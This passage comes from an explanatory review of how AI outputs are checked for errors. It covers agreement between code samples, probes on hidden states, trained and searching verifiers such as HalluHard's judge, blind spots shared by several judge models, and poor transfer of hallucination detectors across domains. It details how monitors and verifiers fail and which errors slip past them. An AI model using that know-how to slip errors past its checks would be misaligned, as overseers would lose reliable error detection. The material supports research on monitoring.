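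One of the issues concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the faulty version and passed on the developers' fix, as it should. But it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error message for an empty list, which the official tests do not require. It therefore accepted some patches that the official tests reject and rejected others that they accept. The issue does not mention the order or an empty list, so it is debatable which tests were right.

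### Formal proof and wrong specifications

Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker confirms by logic that the program meets a written specification. This is the strongest check available where such a specification exists, but someone still has to make sure the specification is right.

For the merging function, one might require that no two records in the output have the same patient number, but a program that deletes every record satisfies this. A second requirement, that every patient number in the input also appear in the output, rules out that program but still allows one that keeps the numbers and drops the allergies. People can add requirements only for the gaps they notice, so others may remain.

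No check in the table helps if the hospital asked for the wrong thing. Suppose it wrote a requirement to merge records with the same name and date of birth. A program that does so will pass tests based on the requirement, and somebody could prove that it meets the requirement. It will also merge the records of two women called Maria Garcia who were born on the same day. Somebody who knows the hospital's patients has to notice that error.

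### Agreement by execution

Running code can help even when nobody knows the right output. The monitor samples several programs for one request, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those with identical results. It then applies the same entropy formula as semantic entropy, but to groups based on behaviour instead of wording.

Suppose the assistant writes five versions of the merging function, and the monitor runs them on three small lists of patient numbers. The table shows how many records each version returns.

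| Version | Method | List 17, 17 | Empty list | List 42, 17, 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up each number in a dictionary | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Sorts the list, then compares neighbours | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Compares every pair of records | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | Compares neighbours without sorting | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | Starts from the first record, then works like A | 1 | Crash | 2 |

A, B and C behave the same way despite being written very differently. D differs from B by only one missing step, so a monitor that compared the text might well group those two together. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 0.95 nats, as in the sotorasib example. The result depends on what counts as the same output. If the monitor compared whole lists instead of counts, B would form its own group, because sorting changes the order of the records. The entropy would then rise to 1.33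 nats, even though no particular order was requested.

Now suppose all five versions match records by name and date of birth. Given the two Maria Garcias, who have different patient numbers, each version returns one record. The entropy is 0, but all five are wrong. A single test that expected two records would have caught the bug. The entropy also depends on the inputs. If no two patients on the test lists shared a name and birthday, versions that match by name and birthday would return the same records as versions that match by number, and a mixture of right and wrong programs would also have an entropy of 0.

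The method assumes, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". This is plausible for slips like D and E, but much less so for a misunderstanding caused by the request. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) samples from several models, which should help with an error that only one model tends to make, but not with one that the request causes in all of them. It also notes that no general method can decide whether two programs give the same output for every input, so the groups are always approximate. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) forms its groups by symbolic execution, which analyzes whole classes of inputs at once instead of testing a few.

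Grouping by behaviour is still a large improvement on grouping by wording. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used a language-comparison model to judge whether programs meant the same. For over 80% of Python prompts, the model put all the samples in a single group, and the resulting scores were close to chance. The generic signal therefore became useful for code only after its central step was replaced with one designed for code.

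### Probes trained on code

A probe could judge whether code is correct without running it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, and the researchers labelled a program correct if it passed all the tests. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from before the model wrote any code, from the end of the code, and from when they asked the model whether the code was correct.

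A probe can get a high AUROC over all the programs either by recognising problems that the model usually fails or by telling a good program from a bad one for the same problem. Campos and colleagues measured the second ability separately.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
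| End of the code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| When asked for a verdict | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe with no access to the code did as well as one with access to all of it. Despite its high AUROC of 0.89, this probe was mainly predicting which problems were hard. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found a similar signal in the prompt alone, and prompt length did not account for it. The probes on gpt-oss did detect something about the individual program, but their same-problem score fell to about 0.6 on a different programming language.

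Changing the language hardly affected a simpler signal, the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the code was correct. Its AUROC was about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.70 for gpt-oss. The probe's AUROC on the same question fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss, so the probe lost its advantage for gpt-oss. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, also found that probes had no consistent advantage over model confidence in six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text.

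Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether probes could pick the correct program out of four. With the best settings, probes on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters chose correctly on 71% to 77% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems. When the researchers kept those settings but fitted the probes on a different set of Python problems, accuracy was only about 36% to 41% for the models with reported results, compared with 25% for guessing. One possible reason is that each training pair contrasted a reference solution with a model's failed attempt, so the probes could learn differences in style. The researchers therefore built pairs that differed only in a planted bug. Probes learned to separate those pairs on BigCodeBench, but this did not transfer to choosing among the benchmark's own candidate programs.

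These studies can't show whether a probe catches errors that tests miss, because test results supplied the labels and the same tests would score perfectly against them. A fair comparison would label programs by expert review or much stronger tests, then score the probe and an ordinary test suite against those labels. Campos and colleagues recommend their predictors for deciding which problems need checking, but not for choosing between programs. Selective checking could save money for a company whose agents write thousands of patches a day. It is less useful to the hospital's programmer, who has only one function to check and can simply run it.

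## The case for a general verifier outside the model

Legal memos and dosing recommendations can't be tested by running them, as code can, and many of an assistant's answers don't belong to any field that has its own monitor. If a hospital's catering manager asks how long cooked rice keeps, for example, there is no patient record, case database or test suite to check the answer against. A monitor can still score the reply by using the answering model's own uncertainty, or by showing a second model the question and the reply and asking whether the reply is right.

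People who favour a general verifier doubt an assumption behind each of the other two kinds of monitor. Reading a self-error signal is worthwhile only if the answering model has information about its errors that an outside verifier lacks or would need more effort to get. Building a monitor for one field is worthwhile only if a capable general model couldn't make the same checks with the same evidence. If both assumptions are wrong, the hospital could use one good verifier in every department and focus on giving it search tools and a record of past mistakes.

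### Learning from eight models' mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption by training two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including medicine and law. Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's for both models' answers. If models had special access to their own errors, Llama should have been better than Qwen at predicting Llama's. Qwen's advantage probably came from greater knowledge of the subjects, since it also scores higher on the exam (83.5% against 78.3%). When the models had to predict from the question alone, without seeing the answer, whether the target would get it right, they did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

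If self-knowledge adds so little, one model can learn to judge the answers of many models. The researchers gave the exam questions to eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, let them answer at length, and had a judge with the answer key grade every response. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the pooled results. Each training example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its response, and a "yes" or "no" label for whether the response was correct. The verifier's score for a new response is the probability it assigns to "yes".

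On Llama3-70B's answers, this verifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own probability of "yes". Llama's probability is a weak baseline, though. Its calibration error (the average gap between its probabilities and how often it was right) was 0.20, about the share of questions it got wrong, as one would expect from a model that gives almost full probability to every answer. The verifier was also tested on two models that had contributed nothing to the training data. On Phi-3-mini it scored 0.88, against 0.64 for the model's own confidence, but on Qwen3-32B, a stronger reasoning model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.86.

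A harder comparison is with a verifier of the same size trained only on the answers of the model it judges. The table gives AUROCs for this single-target verifier and the general one. The last two rows are for text-to-SQL, which means turning a plain-language question into a database query.

| Task | Model judged | Single-target verifier | General verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
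| MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| MMLU | Phi-3-mini (not in training) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B (not in training) | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| Text-to-SQL | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Text-to-SQL | Llama3.1-8B | 0.901 | 0.929 |

The general verifier does best in every row, though only narrowly for Qwen3-32B. It had more training data, since it was trained on eight pooled sets of about 10,000 graded answers and each single-target verifier was trained on one. The Qwen3-8B row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers, because Qwen3-8B trained on its own answers does worse there than Qwen3-8B trained on the pooled answers. However, none of these verifiers is a probe on the target's hidden states, so the table doesn't settle whether those states hold extra information. The text-to-SQL rows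 compare training on pooled answers with training on one model's answers, so they aren't evidence that a verifier trained on exam questions would work on text-to-SQL.

To find out what the verifier relied on, the researchers removed its inputs step by step. Accuracy fell when they removed the wording of the response and kept only the chosen letter, and fell again when they removed the letter. Wording helps because a sentence like "I believe the answer is 4" contains a hint that is missing from "4" alone. In the version that saw only the question and the letter, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This verifier therefore seems to have learned mostly general patterns, such as which answers are true and which questions language models tend to get wrong.

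### New models are easier than new subjects

A verifier that works on models it wasn't trained on may still be less reliable on new kinds of questions. When Xiao and colleagues tested the MMLU-trained verifier on trivia, it ranked answers as well as a verifier trained on trivia (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. It was also less accurate at separating right from wrong answers at a fixed cut-off.

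To correct the verifier's calibration, the researchers set aside only 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 graded answers, and fitted a curve that converts the verifier's raw scores into observed frequencies. Calibration error fell to 0.031, and accuracy rose to match that of the trivia-trained verifier. The AUROC stayed at 0.896.

This is encouraging for anyone who can get 700 graded answers in a new field. But exams and trivia quizzes both consist of short questions with one accepted answer, so moving between them is about the easiest change of subject possible. Recalibration would not fix a verifier that ranked contract clauses badly.

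An operator who can't train a verifier can put the record of past mistakes in the prompt of an untrained one. For each new answer, the researchers retrieved the five most similar graded answers and showed them to an untrained judge. With Qwen3-32B as the judge of Gemma3-27B, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing, so a judge apparently has to be fairly capable to use such examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from Vectara, describes a similar judge for text that a model writes from supplied documents. The judge draws on a pool of human-labelled hallucinations, and Vectara reports that this substantially improves automatic evaluation. The nine models that Ahmed and colleagues tested on clinical notes also benefited from similar cases. All these systems give a general verifier specific examples, which blurs the line between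 generic and domain-specific monitors.

### What only the answering model can tell

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that tests like these had missed something. They compared two kinds of probe that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, without access to any answer. A self-probe uses the internal states of the model that will answer, while an outside probe uses those of a different model processing the same question. The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions.

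Over all the questions, the self-probes had no consistent advantage, as Xiao and colleagues had also found. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics. On 1,000 factual questions, a probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would succeed, but contained no information about Llama, would still be right about Llama on roughly 800. Private information about Llama can improve predictions only on the other 200, and a gain of five percentage points there raises accuracy over the whole set by about one point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

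The researchers therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The self-probes were now about 5% better on factual questions, for every combination of model and question set, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a memory.

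The 5% figure is probably too high, because the way these questions were selected puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Anything an outside probe has learned about its own model's chances of being right is misleading on them. The same disadvantage applied in mathematics, though, and outside probes still kept up there. An operator also can't pick out such questions in advance, since that would require knowing which model is right.

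Still, the result suggests that a self-error signal is worth having when the assistant must recall facts. One model may have memorised the target of an obscure cancer drug while another of the same size has not, and the second model's activations can't reveal what the first has memorised. When the assistant has to multiply a child's weight by a dose per kilogram, an outside model can estimate the difficulty just as well. The self-probe may also have an advantage that this experiment couldn't detect, because the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same set of questions. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues moved from trivia to other subjects, their self-probe generalised much better than a classifier given only the question's text.

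### Doubt supplied from outside

Both probes take their readings before the model has written anything. A model that reasons in steps could in principle detect its mistakes as it makes them, and many agent systems rely on this by prompting the model to report its confidence after each step.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Daniel Theron tested self-monitoring in four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After every step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. On problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, 2,017 attempts contained an error. Average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more on about 9% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B and on less than 2% in the other three models. When Theron compared steps at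 the same position in a solution, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, so it was little or no better than chance at identifying wrong steps.

He then replaced the confidence figure at the wrong step with one of his own and let the model continue. A figure of 10% raised the recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points over a figure of 95%, depending on the model. So these models could often repair a mistake once it was flagged as doubtful, but they did not flag it themselves. A second model could do this, but it would have to be accurate, because the same 10% figure attached to a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

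The experiment covers only the confidence a model states. A probe might have detected errors that the stated confidence missed. Models trained for long reasoning may also check themselves better than the four tested here.

It also contains a small test of an outside verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which Theron used to find the errors. On 200 solutions whose errors, if any, were known, the verifier located the first mistake exactly in 85 of the 100 faulty ones and passed 97 of the 100 sound ones. In a blind check of 30 solutions from the experiment, Theron agreed with it on 28. But the verifier was given the reference solution, which no deployed monitor would have, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on a deployed monitor's accuracy than to a prediction of it.

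### A verifier that searches

When no reference solution exists, a verifier can look for evidence. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark of 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and code. Each conversation includes two follow-up questions, and the answering model must cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark's judge works much as a general monitor would. It takes claims from the answers and searches the web for the cited sources. It can open full documents, including PDFs, and search again if the first results are not enough. It then decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

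Even this general judge needed one adjustment, a different procedure for code. A program may call a function defined a few lines earlier in the same program, and a judge that searched the web for that function would report that it doesn't exist. The judge for code, GPT-5-mini with web search, therefore reads the complete answer. It looks for invented installation steps, imports and function calls, and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one.

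These are the percentages of claims (or, for code, of answers) that the judge marked as hallucinated in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
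| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do show that a model with a search tool still needs a verifier, although search helps a great deal with research and medical questions. Search mostly fixed the problem of invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. A monitor that only checked that each paper existed would have missed most of the errors.

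The judge had two advantages over the models it was checking. It could read PDFs, while the answering models couldn't open the PDF links that their searches returned. It also started from a single claim and a fresh search, while a model that rereads its own conversation treats its earlier mistakes as context. The first advantage would disappear if the answering model got the same tool, but the second may last longer. In the three domains with citations, models made more errors in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came back in later ones.

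A judge that checks claims by searching the web is limited to the sources it can open. *HalluHard* left out Google's models with web search because the judge couldn't open the links they returned. Much legal material requires a subscription, and a hospital's patient records are not on the web.

### General judges next to experts

The benchmark's judge was compared with two postgraduates on ten answers to research questions, a small sample from one of the four domains. Agreement about research papers may not carry over to clinical guidelines or court decisions.

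The evidence is better in medicine. VeriFact runs on a general model, yet it matched the clinicians' final labels more often than individual clinicians matched one another, and MedVAL's medical training gave GPT-4o no advantage. The evidence in law is less favourable. The general models Verma tested often accepted wrong pages, while the legal analysts mostly agreed with the labels. Those two results measure different things, but they don't suggest that the models checked pages as well as the analysts did.

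The difference probably lies in the task. VeriFact's model receives one short claim at a time, along with the relevant facts. In Verma's test, the model had to work out which claim a citation was meant to support, then reject a page that didn't support it even though the page was about the right case and topic.

Kim and colleagues give another reason to expect general models to do well in medicine. Physicians who examined the errors that remained in medical answers attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86% of the comparisons. If reasoning is the usual problem, a verifier that reasons well should catch more errors than one that has read more medicine. This evidence is indirect because these models, too, were answering questions rather than verifying answers. It is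 consistent with the probe experiment, in which an outside model did no worse on reasoning problems, but those problems were school and competition mathematics, which is quite different from reasoning about a clinical timeline.

Experts still have to decide how serious each kind of error is and put that in the verifier's instructions.

### Cost and delay

A verifier that reads the answer once and gives a probability is quick. Xiao and colleagues trained one that took about an eighth of a second per answer. The untrained judge with retrieved examples took 2.6 seconds, about 20 times as long, because it used a larger model and a longer prompt and wrote out its reasoning. Judges that search are slower still, as Liu and colleagues found in tests on legal citations.

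*HalluHard* judged only five claims per answer to keep its costs down. This is a sensible way to estimate an error rate, but it would protect users poorly, because a random check of five claims would find a single wrong claim in a 60-claim answer only one time in 12.

An obvious way to reduce the verifier's work is to run it only on claims flagged by a monitor that takes little compute. In the domain where 2% of claims are wrong, the monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 14 errors and 98 correct claims out of every 1,000. If a searching verifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate then checks those 112 claims, it will confirm about 11 of the errors and wrongly confirm about ten correct claims as errors. Just over half of the final alarms are then right, up from one in eight, and the verifier checks only 11% of the claims. However, the whole system catches 56% of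 the errors, rather than the 80% the verifier would catch if it checked every claim, because the monitor misses six of them. These figures also assume that the verifier is as accurate on flagged claims as on any others, which is optimistic if the flagged claims are the hard ones.

Timing is also a problem for an external verifier. A probe can stop a wrong dose as the model writes it, but a verifier that waits for the complete answer and then searches the web must either delay the answer or correct it after the nurse has read it.

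### Errors that two models share

A second model is less useful as a check when it learned from much the same text as the first. The agreement rates in the probe experiment give some idea of the overlap. If two models failed independently and each was right on 70% of questions, both would be right or both wrong on 58%. To reach 80% by chance, each would need to be right on about 89%, which is more than models of that size usually manage on hard factual questions.

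But two models can fail on the same question by making different mistakes. If the assistant names one wrong protein and the verifier would have named another, the verifier may still object to the answer. The danger is a misconception that both models share. In Churilov's study, for example, all five models invented about 100 of the same package names. Copies of one model, like those in MedGuards, are especially vulnerable, because an error that the first two both overlook never reaches the third.

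*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) has the largest numbers. Frontier models planted errors in code, and three smaller OpenAI models then judged almost 100,000 of the results without knowing which parts were false. Invented imports were the hardest to spot, and 83.5% of them got past all three judges. Most of this overlap comes from how often each judge failed on its own. The average judge missed 93% of the invented imports, and at that rate 80% would get past three independent judges. Shared blindness is clearer for the other kinds of error. The average judge missed about 75% of those, so 42% would get past three independent judges, but about half actually did get past all three.

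A fourth judge of the same kind would help little with the imports, because a plausible package name looks the same whether or not the package exists. Looking up the name in a registry would settle whether the package exists in nearly all of these cases. The judges also came from one company, and judges from several companies might overlap less.

### Verifiers weaker than the model they check

Operators will often want a verifier that is cheaper than the assistant, and so less capable. A small model with search can still usefully check a large one, because checking a claim against a page is easier than producing the claim. The *HalluHard* benchmark relies on this when it uses GPT-5-mini to judge code written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without evidence, a small model can only use what it has memorised and patterns in how models fail.

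Xiao and colleagues show that those patterns can be very useful, since their verifier with 8 billion parameters outperformed the confidence of a model with 70 billion. It did so partly by learning which questions models tend to get wrong. This helps in deciding which answers to send to a person, but it doesn't tell that person which part of the answer is wrong. The verifier's lead also nearly vanished against Qwen3-32B, whose own confidence was already informative. If stronger assistants come with better confidence signals, a small verifier without search will add little, and the hospital would do better to pay for one that can look things up.

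## Does an error signal learned in one domain work in another?

A monitor trained on trivia helps a hospital or a law firm only if its scores still separate right answers from wrong ones in a field its training data didn't cover. Experimental results on this are mixed. Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on mathematics without being trained on any mathematical solutions, but other detectors have dropped almost to chance outside the domain they were trained on.

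### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually measure transfer by collecting labelled answers in several domains, training a separate detector on each domain, and testing every detector on every domain. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells contain each detector's score on new questions from its own training domain. The transfer gap is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the other cells.

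*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* built such a matrix for each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, were enough to predict errors on trivia. To measure how much a neuron contributes to an answer, the researchers multiplied its activation by the size of its outgoing weights:

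c = a × ‖w‖

They then fitted a logistic regression to these values for hundreds of thousands of neurons, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so the resulting classifier uses very few neurons. Two of the trivia classifiers, for example, used 71 and 131. The table shows the AUROCs, averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Moral judgement | Code |
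|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral judgement | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The average was 0.783 when the training and test domains matched and 0.563 when they differed, a gap of 0.220. All five models had a gap, and the smallest was 0.160.

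Scores are best compared within a column of the table, because they come from the same test domain. On law, the detector trained on law scored 0.80 and the one trained on trivia scored 0.58. On code, the trivia detector scored 0.51, but the detector trained on code scored only 0.59, so the score had little room to fall. The low code scores don't explain the overall gap, because without the code row and column, detectors average 0.82 on the domain they were trained on (the diagonal) and 0.59 on other domains.

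A monitor with an AUROC of 0.58 is nearly useless. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 16% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, while a monitor with an AUROC of 0.86 catches about 60%. In a domain where 20% of answers are wrong, about 29% of the weaker monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with about 60% of the stronger monitor's and 20% if answers were flagged at random.

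### Domains that also differ in format

The researchers conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature and that each domain needs its own detector. But the tasks also differed between domains. The models gave open-ended answers only to the trivia questions. They chose among five holdings for the law questions and four answers for the science questions. For finance, they labelled the sentiment of a sentence, and for code, they labelled whether an existing program had a security flaw. No model wrote a legal memo, a financial report or a program, or answered a medical question.

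When a model chooses from a small set of labels, an error detector can use the choice of label as a shortcut. If the model says "vulnerable" far too often, most of its errors will be programs it called vulnerable, so a classifier can score well just by detecting which label the model is about to give. In another domain, activity in the same neurons might be unrelated to errors or might be associated with correct answers.

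Some scores were below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones. The lowest was 0.21, when the researchers applied Nemotron-4B's code detector to moral judgements. The answer labels could explain this, because both tasks have two. If the model overused "yes" in the code task and "no" in moral judgements, a detector that had learned to recognise "yes" would be reliably wrong after the move. The researchers suggest instead that neurons involved in errors about code help to produce correct moral judgements. However, the same move scored 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, so any conflict between the two domains isn't common to all models.

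Format could also explain the best transfers, which were between law and science. Transfer from law to science scored 0.70, and from science to law 0.72. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.87 and 0.85, close to its scores without transfer. The researchers think law and science transfer well because both involve structured reasoning, but they were also the only two multiple-choice sets.

Many of the individual scores are unreliable because the test sets had only 26 to 264 answers. Llama had only 26 usable moral judgements. If half of those were wrong, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. Some of the larger test sets also gave unstable results. Llama's finance detector scored 0.89 on finance in the main results but 0.66 in the robustness check. The averages are much steadier. The mean score without transfer was 0.78 in the main results and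 0.79 in the check. The overall gap is therefore far better supported than the score for any particular pair of domains.

Finding different neurons for different domains, such as trivia and law, also doesn't show that the errors arise differently. When the researchers retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, the two versions shared fewer than half of the neurons that either used. Switching the selected neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they are markers of error more than causes of it. A probe that reads the whole hidden state might transfer better than a classifier that depends on a hundred neurons, but the study did not compare the two.

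### Detectors that recognise the task

A detector can appear to find errors when it has mostly learned to recognize the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed this with RAGTruth, a popular collection of language model outputs based on supplied material. They are answers to questions, summaries, and short texts written from structured data. In the test set for Llama-2-7B, 82% of the texts written from data contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

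A rule that flags every text written from data and passes everything else, regardless of what the model wrote, had an AUROC of 0.712. Established detectors that use the model's internal states scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

The rule does so well because error rates differ between the kinds of answer. With 150 answers of each kind, it flags 123 of the 226 wrong answers (54%) and 27 of the 224 right ones (12%). When a detector has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of right answers it doesn't flag, which here is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71. But the rule flags every text written from data, so someone reading those texts can't use it to tell which of them are wrong. Similarly, if a hospital's assistant made most of its mistakes in law, a monitor could get a similar score by flagging every legal answer, but the lawyer still wouldn't know which answers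 to check.

ReDeEP, the best detector in the comparison, estimates how much the model relied on the supplied material and how much on its stored knowledge. Its token-based version scored 0.73 on the three tasks combined, but 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts written from data when each task was scored separately. The prompts for the last task contain JSON data, and a simple probe could identify those prompts perfectly from the model's activations. A detector trained on all three tasks could therefore learn to respond to JSON.

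Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, after training or tuning them on RAGTruth. All five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP also failed on another collection, Dolly, where it scored 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth and 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly.

These results probably exaggerate how badly internal signals transfer. Each probe used the layer and settings that gave the best overall score on RAGTruth, a score that a probe can raise by recognising the task. With those settings, a linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task, while other settings reached 0.64 to 0.69. A probe chosen for finding errors within a task might have kept more of its accuracy on SQuAD.

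### Transfer in one direction

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a signal that transferred well in one direction and hardly at all in the other. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and a language-inference task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. A probe used the hidden state at the line break just after the answer to predict whether the model would say yes. The table gives the probe's AUROCs. The inference figures cover only the "neither" cases, because the model rarely reconsidered the others.

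| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Inference | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Averaging the two transfer scores would hide this difference behind a respectable 0.76. The researchers think the inference probe relies on a general feature that trivia answers share, while the trivia probe relies on something specific to trivia. For example, an obscure name might be enough to predict that the model will doubt a trivia answer, but inference questions have no such cue. If they are right, trivia is a poor training subject despite its cheap labels.

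But the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, so a monitor that predicted its verdicts perfectly would catch fewer than a third of the errors. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a second attempt would correct a wrong answer. On wrong answers that the model changed, these probes scored 0.55 when trained on trivia and tested on inference, and 0.48 when trained on inference and tested on trivia. One kind of self-assessment may therefore carry over to a new task even when another kind in the same model does not.

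### Cases where transfer worked

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer with a probe that reads every layer. The probe treats the hidden states from successive layers as a sequence, and a small attention network learns which layers matter. The researchers tested it on 20 pairs of training and test sets, using five open models. On average, its AUROC was 1% to 6% higher than that of a probe on the last layer, depending on the model, and 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes. Its advantage was smaller over a probe on the single layer that had worked best in the training domain, and for one model it did slightly worse than that probe.

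These are gains over other probes, and the actual scores can still be poor. On the original Llama-7B, a probe trained on trivia scored 0.82 on trivia but 0.57 on questions about which country a city is in. A probe trained on real Google queries scored 0.87 on those queries and 0.56 on the city questions. The 20 pairs come from five sets of short factual questions, so none of them tests transfer to medicine, law or code.

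Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got much better results on almost the same transfer: their probes, trained on trivia questions, scored 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about cities. They used a simpler probe, read it at the end of the question instead of the end of the answer, and tested different models. The probe's design probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Suresh and colleagues tried several designs on Llama-7B and all of them scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on this transfer. The choice of model or where the probe reads may matter more.

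Transfer has succeeded more clearly in arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on plain sums such as 327 + 471. Each probe read the hidden state of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign and predicted whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right. On a test set where half the answers were wrong, most of the probes were over 90% accurate. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to word problems that the model solved in steps. The probes were about 85% accurate, nearly as accurate as probes trained on the word problems.

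Sun and colleagues kept only word problems that required addition, so the model was doing the same calculation as in the sums, even though the problems looked very different. They also had the model write every step as an equation, so the probe could always read at an equals sign. They showed that the signal survives a change of context, but not that a probe trained on addition can detect a wrong dose when the model has chosen the wrong formula.

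The result also fits the idea that the trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed on word problems because it took its reading too early. But the probe was also trained on a different kind of error, which could also explain the failure, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

A change of wording is an even easier test. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong under a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Probes that detected these errors under one kind of prompt also worked under others. This is useful to an operator, because staff phrase their questions in many ways. But all the questions came from the same two collections of general knowledge, so the result is little evidence about whether a probe would work on a new subject.

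### How much scores vary without transfer

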